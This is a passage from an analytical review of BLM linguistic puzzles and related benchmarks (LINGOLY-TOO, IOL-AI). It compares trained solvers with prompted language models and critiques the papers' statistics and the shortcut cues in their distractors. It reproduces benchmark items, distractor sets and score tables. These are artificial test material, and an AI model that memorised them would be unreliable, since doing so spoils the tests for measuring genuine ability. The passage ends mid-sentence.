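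Samo and Merlo's paper gives error counts for English, with Electra's vectors and 300 test puzzles per column. "Same words" corresponds to Type I and "varied words" to Type III:

| Option chosen | "Break" class, same words | "Break" class, varied words | "Paint" class, same words | "Paint" class, varied words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 272 | 247 | 245 | 271 |
| Same structure, wrong role for the subject | 21 | 49 | 35 | 12 |
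| Any other option | 7 | 4 | 20 | 17 |

On the "break" class, the solver's most common error was choosing a sentence like "the student broke" instead of one like "the vase broke". Merlo and colleagues also found this error, and suggest that the solver tends to read the first noun as an agent, as people do. With varied words, the solver wrongly chose an agent 49 times and a theme only 12 times, which fits this idea. With repeated words, it more often made the opposite mistake, choosing a sentence like "the vase painted", which counts against their explanation. Four of the seven context sentences in those puzzles have the theme as their subject, so the solver may have been following the majority.

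Some errors on the "break" class are also less serious than the label suggests. The list of change-of-state verbs includes "bake" and "fry", and "the chef baked" is an ordinary English sentence that is wrong only because it doesn't fit the sequence.

### Did the solver learn grammar but not the sequence?

Merlo and colleagues conclude from the errors that the solver has learned the grammatical properties, especially for spray/load and agreement, but has trouble with the logic of the sequence.

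The agreement puzzles support this. In one, the right answer is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken", and a typical wrong choice has "program" instead of "programs". The verb in the wrong choice still agrees with its subject, and the only mistake is that the number of another noun doesn't follow the pattern.

The spray/load puzzles support it much less. The evidence there is a set of errors from the hardest combination, which Merlo and colleagues describe as grammatically correct sentences that don't fit the sequence:

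| Label | Example of the error | Possible English? |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-NP | The buyer can load bags the tools | No |
| Alt-PP | The buyer can load in bags with the tools | Doubtful |
| LexPrep | The buyer can load bags under the tools | Yes, with another meaning |

Samo and colleagues had taken the first two kinds of error as signs that the solver had *not* learned the syntax, which is the more natural reading of "load bags the tools". In the other combinations, the most common error was assigning the wrong roles, as in "Bags can load the buyer with the tools". This is also a failure of grammar, at least of the part that links roles to positions.

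For the "break" class, the same kind of mistake leads to opposite conclusions in the two 2026 papers. Samo and Merlo count "the artist broke" as a grammar error and conclude that the solver learned the sequence but makes many grammatical errors. Merlo and colleagues call it a mistake in linking syntax to meaning when they introduce the puzzle, but a sequence error when they discuss a later solver. Samo and Merlo's classification is better because the option has the right verb form and ending and violates only the hidden role rule. The solver had therefore learned most of the visible pattern and was weakest on the roles, which distinguish "break" from "paint".

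The papers also disagree on whether the solver applies rules or relies on similarity. Samo and colleagues noticed that it often chose sentences like "The buyer was loaded bags with the tools", which is ungrammatical but passive, like six of the seven context sentences. They took this as a sign that the solver had learned by overall similarity and had not separated the rules from one another. Merlo and colleagues say that models seem to solve BLMs analytically and not by analogy. Errors alone aren't enough to settle this, because a solver with an incomplete set of rules would also make errors that resemble the context.

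### German, Italian and Hebrew

Languages mark alternations differently, and Samo and Merlo used this to build further datasets. For English, German and Italian, they wrote puzzles about cooking, with relative clauses to reveal the roles:

- The chef melts the cheese
- The chef that melts the cheese
- The cheese that the chef melts
- The cheese that melts

The right answer is "The cheese melts", and the distractors are "The chef melts" and "The cheese melts the chef". A second version starts from the intransitive and has the transitive as its answer. English scores were 0.983 and 0.971 in the two directions, against 0.33 for guessing. Samo and Merlo argue that this template requires a solver to map relations rather than surface similarities. But when the words stay the same, removing "that" from the last sentence gives the answer in either direction. Samo and Merlo chose food partly because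 it makes agents and themes easy to tell apart, even for a solver that doesn't know the verb.

German articles can show the roles directly. "The cheese" is "der Käse" as a subject and "den Käse" as an object, but only the masculine article changes this way. The solver did better when every noun was masculine than when the genders were mixed, reaching 0.950 with the transitive as the answer. It seems to have used the article's marking when it was available.

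Italian marks the verb instead. "The butter melts" is "il burro si scioglie", which is ungrammatical without "si". Both 2026 papers say that the solver largely learned this. But in Samo and Merlo's counts for the Italian "break" class, 26 of 300 answers lacked "si" when the words stayed the same, and 76 of 300, about a quarter, lacked it in the harder condition, where the words varied. One row of the Italian table repeats the English figures, so the other rows may also contain mistakes.

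Hebrew forms related verbs by fitting a root, such as the consonants k-t-b for writing, into different patterns. The Hebrew puzzles use four of these patterns: a basic one, a passive one, a causative one and the passive of the causative. The context contains two sentences in each of three patterns and one in the fourth, and the solver has to find another sentence in the fourth pattern. Unlike in the European puzzles, any of the four patterns can be the right answer, so a solver can't succeed by learning one answer and ignoring the context, though it can still succeed by matching the last verb's form.

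With full sentences from news and encyclopedias, the solver's errors were close to chance when it used vectors from Electra, and it did better with vectors from AlephBERT, a model for Hebrew. Given only the verbs, it did about equally well with both, though with Electra's vectors it confused the two causative patterns, which look alike. Samo and Merlo treat this as a comparison between a multilingual model and a Hebrew one, but they used a version of Electra that Google trained on English, so its failure on Hebrew sentences is weak evidence about multilingual models.

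### Synthetic and natural sentences

Most of these puzzles use sentences that researchers or language models made for the purpose. Samo and Merlo (2026), in *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data*, tested how much that matters, using passives in French and Italian. Their template varies three things: whether the verb is active or passive, whether the sentence names one participant or two, and whether it is a question or a statement. This is their English illustration:

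1. Does the customer pay the bill?
2. The student gets the prize.
3. Does the teacher explain?
4. The car moves.
5. Why is the case studied by the lawyer?
6. The key is found by the boy.
7. When was the screen touched?

The missing sentence is a passive statement with no agent, such as "The plants were watered". The four distractors are a passive with an agent, an active sentence with an object, an active sentence without an object, and a question.

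Samo and Merlo filled the template in two ways. For the synthetic version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote short English sentences and translated them, and a speaker of both languages corrected the few mistakes. The natural version came from collections of real text in which linguists have marked the grammar of each sentence. A natural right answer in French is "Le château est ensuite vendu plusieurs fois" ("The castle is then sold several times"), and a synthetic one is "Les données ont été analysées" ("The data were analysed"). The researchers used 2,000 puzzles per dataset, 80% of them for training. These are the F1 scores with encoders built for each language, where guessing gives 0.20:

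| Training sentences | Test sentences | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Natural | Natural | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Natural | Synthetic | Above 0.62 | Close to 0.77 |

A solver trained on synthetic sentences scored perfectly on them but did little better than guessing on real ones. Training on real sentences gave lower scores, but what the solver learned carried over to both kinds of test. Samo and Merlo conclude that the variety of real text, with its names, rare words and extra phrases, makes the solver more likely to learn the abstract pattern, while synthetic text lets it rely on artefacts.

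The transfer failure is convincing, but the perfect score may have a simpler cause than artefacts of style. DeepSeek wrote 500 sentences for each structure, so 2,000 puzzles must use each correct answer about four times on average. Samo and Merlo kept whole puzzles from appearing in both training and test. Unless they also kept the sentences separate, the solver had already seen many of the test answers marked as correct. Length is another possible cause, since the synthetic sentences contain almost nothing besides the verb and its participants. A solver trained on them has never had to find a passive among other phrases. Testing longer and more varied synthetic sentences would show whether the problem is that a machine wrote them or that they are so similar.

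A solver doesn't need to know much about roles to succeed on the natural sentences either. Every distractor differs visibly from the right answer, through an active verb, a phrase naming the agent or a question mark. None keeps the form and swaps the roles, as "The witch breaks by chance" does. The template also labels the subject of any active verb as an agent, including the car in "The car moves". With vectors from Electra, an encoder trained on English, the solver trained on natural French scored 0.99 on synthetic French, so it was probably relying on a few visible markers.

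The same study makes the high scores on the cooking puzzles harder to interpret. Those solvers were also trained and tested on sentences from a single source, and nobody has yet tested them on cooking sentences from real text.

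## Small trained solvers and prompted reasoning models on the same puzzles

Unlike the trained solvers, a prompted model gets no practice on a template. In a paper presented at a conference in March 2026, Jiang and Merlo gave both kinds of system the same puzzles. A small solver that reads BERT's sentence vectors reached an F1 of 0.95 after training on 100 puzzles. The best of eight prompted models, OpenAI's o3, scored about 0.87 without any solved examples. But with five solved examples, a much weaker prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached the small solver's level. The puzzles also contain cues that could lead either kind of system to the answer without a rule about roles.

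### The "roll" puzzle

Most of the experiment uses 18 verbs of motion, such as "roll", "drop" and "slide". Each puzzle has two parallel sets of four sentences, which Jiang and Merlo call paradigms, and the solver has to supply the last sentence of the second:

| | First paradigm | Second paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 1. The man rolled the dice | 5. The explorer rolled the mat |
| Hint about the agent | 2. The man did it | 6. The explorer did it |
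| Hint about the theme | 3. The dice was in the cup | 7. The mat was into a pillow |
| Intransitive | 4. The dice rolled in the cup | 8. ? |

The man is to the dice as the explorer is to the mat, so the answer is "The mat rolled into a pillow". (The paper's illustration has "dice" instead of "mat" in sentence 5, apparently by mistake.) The hints convey the roles without using grammatical terms, since whoever "did it" must be the agent.

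Merlo and colleagues wrote 64 pairs of sentences by hand and then used RoBERTa and GPT-4 to vary the words, and the resulting sentences are often odd. Two raters gave "The numbers rolled into a pillow" full marks for grammar and the lowest mark for plausibility. A prompted model that prefers plausible sentences might therefore choose "The explorer rolled into a pillow" over the right answer, while a trained solver has had the chance to learn that plausibility doesn't matter here.

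Jiang and Merlo classify the six distractors by what is wrong with them:

| Option | Wrong paradigm | Wrong structure | Wrong roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mat rolled into a pillow (right) | | | |
| The explorer rolled into a pillow | | | yes |
| The explorer was into a pillow | | yes | yes |
| The mat rolled the explorer | | yes | yes |
| The man rolled in the cup | yes | | yes |
| The man was in the cup | yes | yes | yes |
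| The dice rolled the man | yes | yes | yes |

They write that each distractor breaks exactly one constraint, but by their own classification only "The explorer rolled into a pillow" breaks just one. The other five break two or three, and all six get the roles wrong.

Every distractor mentions an agent, and the right answer never does. Most agents in the examples are people, so a solver could find the answer without reading the context, by picking the only option that doesn't mention a person. Two more distractors would prevent this. "The dice rolled in the cup" is wrong only in its paradigm, and "The mat was into a pillow" is wrong only in its structure. Jiang and Merlo don't discuss the person cue or test a solver on the options alone, so we don't know how much of any score depends on it.

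### Training the small solver

Jiang and Merlo tried two small networks: a fully connected one, like the one Merlo and colleagues used, and a convolutional one, which did better. The convolutional network stacks the seven sentence vectors and slides a small window over them, which lets it combine information from neighbouring sentences. Jiang and Merlo report about half a million parameters for each network. That figure fits the convolutional network, but the layer sizes they list for the fully connected one imply about 24 million.

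Jiang and Merlo trained the solver on between 10 and 2,700 puzzles. Its score levelled off at around 0.98 with 1,000 to 1,200 puzzles. It also did well when trained on puzzles with one verb throughout and tested on puzzles whose two paradigms had different verbs. They take this as confirmation that it had learned structural relationships and not surface patterns. But the cue in the options works equally well with any verb, so a solver that relied on it would pass this test too.

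To find out what made learning fast, they compared five versions of the context:

| Version | Sentences, in order |
|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Shuffled | All seven in random order |
| Transposed | 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4 |
| First paradigm removed | 5, 6, 7 |
| Role hints removed | 1, 4, 5 |

The solver learned faster from the base version than from the shuffled or transposed one, but after 1,000 training puzzles its test error was below 3.3% in every version. For "roll" verbs, the advantage of analogical organisation is slight and appears mostly between 500 and 1,500 training puzzles, although it is described in the abstract as the main driver of efficient learning.

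With "roll" verbs, the solver learned faster from some versions than from others, so it didn't ignore the context completely. But it scored high on every version, as a solver that looked only at the options would, so it may have needed the context only early in training. The evidence that it used the context is stronger for "bake" verbs, where the agent stays the subject. For these, the base version beat the shuffled one by 0.22 to 0.34 at the three training sizes for which Jiang and Merlo give the difference.

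Jiang and Merlo also looked at which errors disappeared during training. Answers like "The man rolled in the cup" fell most steeply. Jiang and Merlo infer that the solver learned to stay in the right paradigm before it learned finer distinctions between roles. But that answer also has the wrong roles, so learning about roles could have produced the same fall.

### Eight prompted models

Four of the prompted models were reasoning models and four were standard ones. The prompt instructed each model to read the context, write a provisional answer, compare it with the options and then write out its final choice in full. Any sentence that wasn't among the options counted as an error. Writing out the sentence is harder than naming a letter, but it prevents a model from scoring by favouring one letter, such as A.

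These are the F1 scores when the prompt did not also ask for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, one example | Base, five examples | Shuffled, no examples | Shuffled, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
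| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B (standard) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (standard) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (standard) | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

Jiang and Merlo quote 0.87 for o3, which is close to the average of this 0.88 and the 0.85 it scored when asked to reason step by step.

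Without examples, the reasoning models scored clearly higher than DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, but with five examples, those two models scored higher than all the reasoning models. Llama scored 0.96 when also asked to reason step by step, about the same as the trained solver after training on 100 puzzles. Counted in puzzles, Llama needed less task-specific data than the trained solver for a similar score, in contrast to the abstract's claim that the small solvers achieved higher scores from "far fewer task-specific data".

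Llama's score rose from 0.30 to 0.94 with no change to its parameters, so the first score can't mean that it lacked the knowledge the puzzles require. "The explorer rolled into a pillow" is a reasonable continuation for a reader who doesn't know what kind of pattern to look for. The examples show which kind counts, but all five of their answers also consist of a thing, a verb and a place, with no person. A model could copy that form without working out any roles.

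Some of the low scores may have little to do with grammar. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.11, below the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven options, perhaps because it often wrote sentences that weren't on the list. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some of its runs must have gone very well and others very badly. A failure to follow the answer format would produce such variation more easily than a partial grasp of "roll" would.

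Asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect, which Jiang and Merlo take to mean that the puzzles require pattern recognition more than multi-step reasoning. The comparison is a weak test of that because reasoning models reason whether asked to or not, and even in the plain prompt, every model was asked for a provisional answer and the hypotheses it had considered. Jiang and Merlo also limited outputs to 2,046 tokens. If that limit included reasoning, it may have cut some models off before they reached an answer.

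Shuffling lowered every reasoning model's score, although it hardly affected DeepSeek-R1 when given five examples. Jiang and Merlo write that the shuffled version was consistently the worst for every model, but without examples DeepSeek-V3 and both Llama models did worse on the transposed one. In a shuffled puzzle, a solver first has to sort the sentences into two sets and find which set is missing a sentence. A model could fail at that step even if it has learned how "roll" alternates.

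One number in the paper's error analysis doesn't fit its table of scores. According to the error analysis, o3 without examples answered 55% of base puzzles and 24% of shuffled ones correctly. F1 combines precision and recall, and a model that gets 55% of the puzzles right has a recall of 0.55. Even with perfect precision, its score would be

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.55) / (1 + 0.55) = 0.71

The table lists 0.85 to 0.88. For shuffled puzzles, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.39, but the table lists about 0.70. The two sets of figures may come from different runs or ways of counting. If the 55% figure is right, o3 trailed the trained solver by much more than in the headline comparison.

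### Why removing the first paradigm can help

If the models solved the puzzles by matching the explorer and the mat to the man and the dice, removing the man and the dice should make the puzzles harder. Often it made them easier. These scores are again without the request for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | No examples: base | No examples: first paradigm removed | No examples: role hints removed | Five examples: base | Five examples: first paradigm removed | Five examples: role hints removed |
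|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.88 | above 0.99 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.96 | above 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
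| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

With five examples, seven of the eight models did better without the first paradigm, and o3 got every puzzle right. Without examples, all four reasoning models did worse when the first paradigm was missing, while DeepSeek-V3 and both Llama models did far better. These results, from Jiang and Merlo's table, contradict their claim that removal sometimes helped reasoning models even without examples, and their suggestion that analogical structure matters less to a model that already reasons well.

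The wording of the puzzles suggests another explanation, which is not in the paper. Three of the distractors are about the man, the dice and the cup, and these nouns occur only in the first paradigm. Once that paradigm is removed, a model can rule out all three because their nouns are not in the context. This is the word-overlap cue from the entailment tests, except that here it helps the model find the right answer. Ruling out the three distractors raises the score expected from guessing from one in seven (0.14) to one in four (0.25).

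That alone can't explain Llama 3.3's 0.69, but there is a second cue. The last sentence of the context is "The mat was into a pillow", and putting the verb "rolled" into it gives the right answer. The full puzzle ends with the same sentence, but more of its options closely resemble a sentence in the context. "The man rolled in the cup" is one word away from sentence 4, and "The man was in the cup" is one word away from sentence 3. Without the first paradigm, only the right answer and "The explorer was into a pillow" are one word away from any sentence in the context. A solver that chose between those two at random would score 0.50, which is what Llama 3.2 3B scored, though this may be a coincidence. The paper breaks down errors only for o3 and the trained solver, so we can't check which wrong option Llama chose.

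Removing the first paradigm also leaves a shorter puzzle, which might be easier for that reason. The version without role hints is a useful control because it has three sentences as well:

- The man rolled the dice
- The dice rolled in the cup
- The explorer rolled the mat

Both cues fail in this version. The context no longer mentions the pillow, so the right answer contains a noun the model hasn't read, while every word of the wrong answer "The man rolled in the cup" appears in the context. Putting a verb into the last sentence doesn't help either. Llama 3.3 scored 0.31 on this version without examples, no better than on the full puzzle. With five examples, all eight models did worse on it than on the version without the first paradigm, so shortness doesn't explain the better scores on that version. It is also hard to tell from this comparison what the role hints contribute, because removing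 them also removes the place named in the right answer.

The results on the transposed version also fit this account. Its last sentence is "The dice rolled in the cup", so a model that builds its answer from the last sentence gets the wrong paradigm. DeepSeek-V3's score without examples fell from 0.49 to 0.14, which is chance level, though its scores varied a lot between runs.

The reasoning models probably did worse without examples because the puzzle's three remaining sentences don't show what the fourth should be. Five solved examples would supply the missing pattern if they have the same form as the test puzzle, because each would then be a complete paradigm. In that case, o3 still had an analogy to use when it scored 1.00, but it came from the examples instead of the puzzle.

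Adding an irrelevant sentence to the shortened puzzle, such as "The man left the dice and the cup at home", could separate these explanations. It would restore the nouns of the three outside distractors but not the pattern. If scores fell, that would mean word overlap had been helping.

### Unequal training

The trained solver learned from puzzles in which one option was marked right and six wrong, so 100 puzzles gave it 600 comparisons. It could go through them up to 120 times. A model prompted without examples had only the instructions. Jiang and Merlo accept that the solver and the prompted models were not matched in computation or in exposure to data. A matched experiment would train Llama on the same 100 puzzles, or at least put all 100 in its prompt.

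The solver also starts with a great deal that BERT learned in pretraining. Jiang and Merlo chose BERT partly because it is weaker than newer encoders, so that the results would reflect the arrangement of the puzzles more than the quality of the vectors. They also argue that comparing the base and shuffled versions controls for BERT's pretraining, though they accept that this doesn't fully settle the question. Both versions use the same encoder, so any difference between them must come from the order of the sentences. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.95 comes from BERT. Running the same solver on vectors from an untrained encoder, or on simple word counts, would show this better. If word counts did nearly as well, the solver would need very little grammar from BERT.

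Jiang and Merlo list other limits. Linguists have to design the paradigms and distractors by hand, the tests cover only English verb alternations, and pattern completion may favour analogical reasoning over other ways of using language. They report no human scores, so it is unclear whether a person seeing such a puzzle for the first time would score higher than 0.87.

The prompted models were also not tested on the "bake" puzzles, which would show whether a model scored 0.96 on "roll" by always choosing the thing over the person.

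### Italian puzzles in a public benchmark

Prompted models did much worse on the Italian BLMs in CALAMITA, a collection of Italian-language tests to which more than 80 people contributed. Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, report results for four standard models on agreement, on change-of-state verbs like "break" and on object-drop verbs like "eat". The words varied within each puzzle. These are the F1 scores:

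| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | Llama 3.1 70B, one example | Llama 3.1 8B, one example | Anita 8B, one example | Minerva 7B, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Change of state | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Object drop | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Training in Italian didn't help Anita, a version of Llama 8B further trained on instructions translated into Italian, or Minerva, a model trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English.

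With one example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.78 on the English "roll" puzzles, and the similar Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.19 on the Italian change-of-state puzzles. This gap shouldn't be attributed to Italian, because the puzzles also differ in other ways. The Italian puzzles have no sentences like "The man did it" to indicate the roles. Merlo and colleagues' Italian templates for these verbs also have ten options instead of seven, because two extra distractors test the use of "si". The testing procedure may also matter. For multiple-choice tasks, CALAMITA compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without letting it write anything first. It also leaves out the formatting that chat models are trained with, unless a task's designers request it.

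Nissim and colleagues conclude that the models master syntax and its links to meaning but fail to understand the puzzle's pattern. The agreement errors give this some support, since most involved the sequence rather than the match between subject and verb. The evidence from the verb alternations is much weaker. Without examples, the models scored no better than chance and spread their errors fairly evenly over the wrong options, as a model that knew no Italian grammar would. With one example, they favoured two kinds of distractor that reflect a preference for agents, which looks more like trouble with semantic roles than mastery of them.

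The newest model in either study is a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025. Nobody appears to have published BLM scores for a model released in 2026, and Idiap Research Institute's *Publications of Chunyang Jiang sorted by journal and type* lists no later test of prompted models. Testing newer models on the existing "roll" puzzles might not reveal much, because the models of 2024 and 2025 already scored close to full marks when given a few examples. The puzzles would first need distractors that assign the roles correctly but contain some other error.

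## Reasoning models on puzzles rewritten to hide familiar words and formats

OpenAI's o3 did well on the "roll" puzzles without solved examples, but those puzzles were in English, which it had read in vast quantities. A stricter test is a counterfactual variant, here meaning a puzzle rewritten so that nothing in it looks familiar. If reasoning at length makes a model less dependent on surface form, rewriting the puzzles should reduce reasoning models' accuracy less than standard models'. This seems to be true of puzzles about little-known languages, though the direct comparisons are small. On coloured-grid puzzles, reasoning models often reach the right answer by a rule the designers didn't intend.

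### Respelling a language

In linguistics olympiads, school students get sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out enough of its grammar to translate new ones. *LINGOLY* uses 1,133 such problems in more than 90 languages to test language models. But a model's training data may already include some of the language. GPT-4o could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even when the prompt left out the examples needed to work out the translation.

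To prevent this, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, respelled the languages by exchanging their letters. Below are four sentences from a Rapa Nui puzzle that Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use as an example, followed by the sentence to translate. The respelling is invented for illustration. It turns every vowel into another vowel (a→u, u→i, i→o, o→e, e→a) and every consonant into another consonant (t→ŋ, ŋ→p, p→m, m→v, v→k, k→r, r→n, n→t):

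| English | Rapa Nui | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| We see you | tike'a tātou koe | ŋora'u ŋūŋei rea |
| We hear you | ŋaro'a tātou koe | pune'u ŋūŋei rea |
| We bite the bone | ŋau tātou ivi | pui ŋūŋei oko |
| We hit the bird | pu'a tātou manu | mi'u ŋūŋei vuti |
| The bird bites you (answer) | ŋau manu koe | pui vuti rea |

In the original, only "tātou" appears in all four examples, so it means "we". The first two also share "koe", which must be "you". The order is therefore verb, subject, object, and the answer is "ŋau manu koe". The same steps give "pui vuti rea" in the last column, where knowing Rapa Nui or a related language does not help.

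Respelling a puzzle carelessly can make it unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" changes with the last vowel of the word: "-siz" after e or i, "-suz" after o or u, "-süz" after ö or ü, and "-sız" after a or ı. A solver can find this pattern because the vowels in each pair sound alike. Khouja and colleagues therefore allowed respellings to swap the pair e/i with o/u, but never to split a pair. They wrote rules like this for each of 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They also removed the names of the languages and kept loanwords that a solver might need to recognise. The test has up to six respellings per problem and 6,995 questions in total, and only exact answers count.

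### Scores before and after

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the respelled ones, where GPT-5 scored highest. Reasoning helped with the respelled problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 when it reasoned first and 0.30 when it didn't. But a better solver should do better on both versions, so this gain alone doesn't show that reasoning makes a model less dependent on familiar spelling. To test that, we need to know how much of its original score each model keeps after respelling.

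Khouja and colleagues give both scores for four models on five problems from the 2025 contest, which nobody had yet published online:

| Model | Original | Respelled | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |
| GPT-4o (standard) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 56% |

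The two reasoning models kept more of their accuracy on the rewritten puzzles, as we'd expect if reasoning partly replaces remembered knowledge. But there were only five problems, and o3-mini's accuracy was low to begin with. The models also lost accuracy on problems that weren't online, which shows that they weren't just recalling published answers.

Models' prior knowledge of the languages explains at least part of the loss. Averaged over all models, scores fell by 0.59 on both a Japanese and a Finnish problem, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. Among the harder problems, models generally lost more on languages with more speakers. When the prompt left out the information needed to solve a problem, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the originals and 0.02 on the respelled versions.

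Khouja and colleagues also scored each model by its worst result among the versions of a question. GPT-5's score then dropped to 0.29, and they conclude that its reasoning is brittle. Some of this drop comes from the scoring method, because a solver that answers each version correctly 80% of the time, with independent random errors, would answer all six correctly only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Asking the same version six times would show how much of the drop comes from the spelling.

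### Does respelling make the puzzles harder?

Respelling might hurt a model for a reason unrelated to knowledge, because a respelled word breaks into unusual tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, by forcing it to read the puzzle language letter by letter. These are its scores, in per cent:

| How the model reads the words | Original | Respelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
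| Usual tokens | 8.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| A dash between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Splitting the words into single letters didn't raise the scores, so Khouja and colleagues conclude that unusual tokens alone can't explain the drop. However, splitting greatly narrowed the gap between the original and rewritten versions, so much of the original spelling's advantage may depend on familiar tokens. Knowledge of the words could still explain that advantage, because a model probably recognises words it knows by their tokens. Aya scored below 9% throughout and gave more unusable answers when the words were split, so the experiment is weak evidence for either explanation.

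The strange spelling may also make the problems harder for anyone. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave six easy problems to 172 English speakers who spoke no other language, half of them in a respelled version. Although these people didn't know the languages to begin with, they scored 5.8 percentage points lower on the respelled problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models lost about as much on the same six problems, and the average score across all models fell further, from 0.45 to 0.37.

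That is the best evidence in the study that reasoning reduces dependence on spelling, since it suggests that reasoning models lost no more than people did. But most people scored close to zero, so 5.8 points may be a large share of what they got right. The six languages were also obscure, such as Warlpiri and Kabyle, and the models may have known little about them to begin with.

The same problem appears in logic. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues rewrote logic problems in equivalent but unfamiliar forms and found that models that handled the standard forms well often failed on the rewritten ones.

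### Medals, and marks for the rules

Newer models are much better at these puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which no model could have seen. Members of the official jury marked five of the systems using largely the same scheme as for the human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, well above the gold-medal threshold of 70 and enough for fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for a silver medal. The best combination of answers from four medium-sized open models scored only 20.3.

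Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and all background information. Scores fell slightly on average across seven models, but no single model's change was statistically significant. Only Yélî Dnye showed a clear effect, with scores falling by 5.8 points. Its name contains a clue, because "dnye" means "language" and one of the questions depends on it. This test is milder than respelling because the words don't change. But the web contains very little text in any of these languages, so the models had much less to remember than they would for Italian or Japanese.

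An olympiad jury awards marks for stating the rules as well as for the translations, so the two can be compared. The best models stated mostly good rules. But the jurors noticed that models tended to explain one question at a time, whereas people look for a compact analysis of the whole problem. In Yélî Dnye, for example, some colour terms are formed by doubling another word. Gemini at first derived the names of objects from colours instead, but gave the correct account when a later question asked explicitly how the colour terms arise. The testers had asked for a separate explanation with each question, which must have encouraged such contradictions, but a person who had found the rule would have used it throughout. No model identified the ending "-a-" that marks part of the past tense in Komnzo, though some of the students did.

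The same study has mixed evidence on written reasoning. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 26.7 with reasoning and 19.4 without. Reasoning also raised the share of tasks where it followed the required answer format from 64% to 93%, so part of the improvement came from formatting rather than grammar. An accompanying contest for small models limited teams to one modest graphics processor and 30 minutes. Among the 25 teams that tried both ways, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores by about 1.5 points on average, though this may be because long reasoning used up their time.

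### Examples from related languages

Respelling is meant to make knowledge of other languages useless. Ramji and Ramji did the opposite and tried to get more out of it, with a method called analogical prompting. For a puzzle in Montenegrin, one model first identifies the family (Slavic), picks related languages that it knows better, such as Croatian, and writes translation examples in them. A model then solves the puzzle using both the original examples and the new ones. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on puzzles written for a 2024 benchmark:

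| Solver | Best score without added examples | Examples by GPT-4o | Examples by Llama 3.1 405B | Examples by Aya 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.8 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Aya 35B | 23.5 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 15.4 |

Both large models improved, whichever model wrote the examples. Aya did worse with any added examples, including its own, although the examples it wrote helped Llama. Ramji and Ramji infer that the difficult part is applying what the examples show.

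"Analogical" here means solving a problem with the help of similar solved problems, which is closer to exemplar analogy than to Gentner's matching of relations. Croatian and Montenegrin have similar words and grammar, so the gain could come from either. Respelling the Montenegrin would help separate the two, because a model told the language family could still use Slavic grammar without being able to rely on familiar words.

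### Invented languages in a prompt

Models tested on an artificial language can't rely on what they already know about a real one. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) turned psychology experiments on people into prompts for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

In one, the learner reads about nine invented nouns. Some take the plural ending -ka, as in "mawg" and "mawgka", and the others each have an irregular ending. The learner then has to form plurals of six new nouns. These are the percentages of new plurals with -ka:

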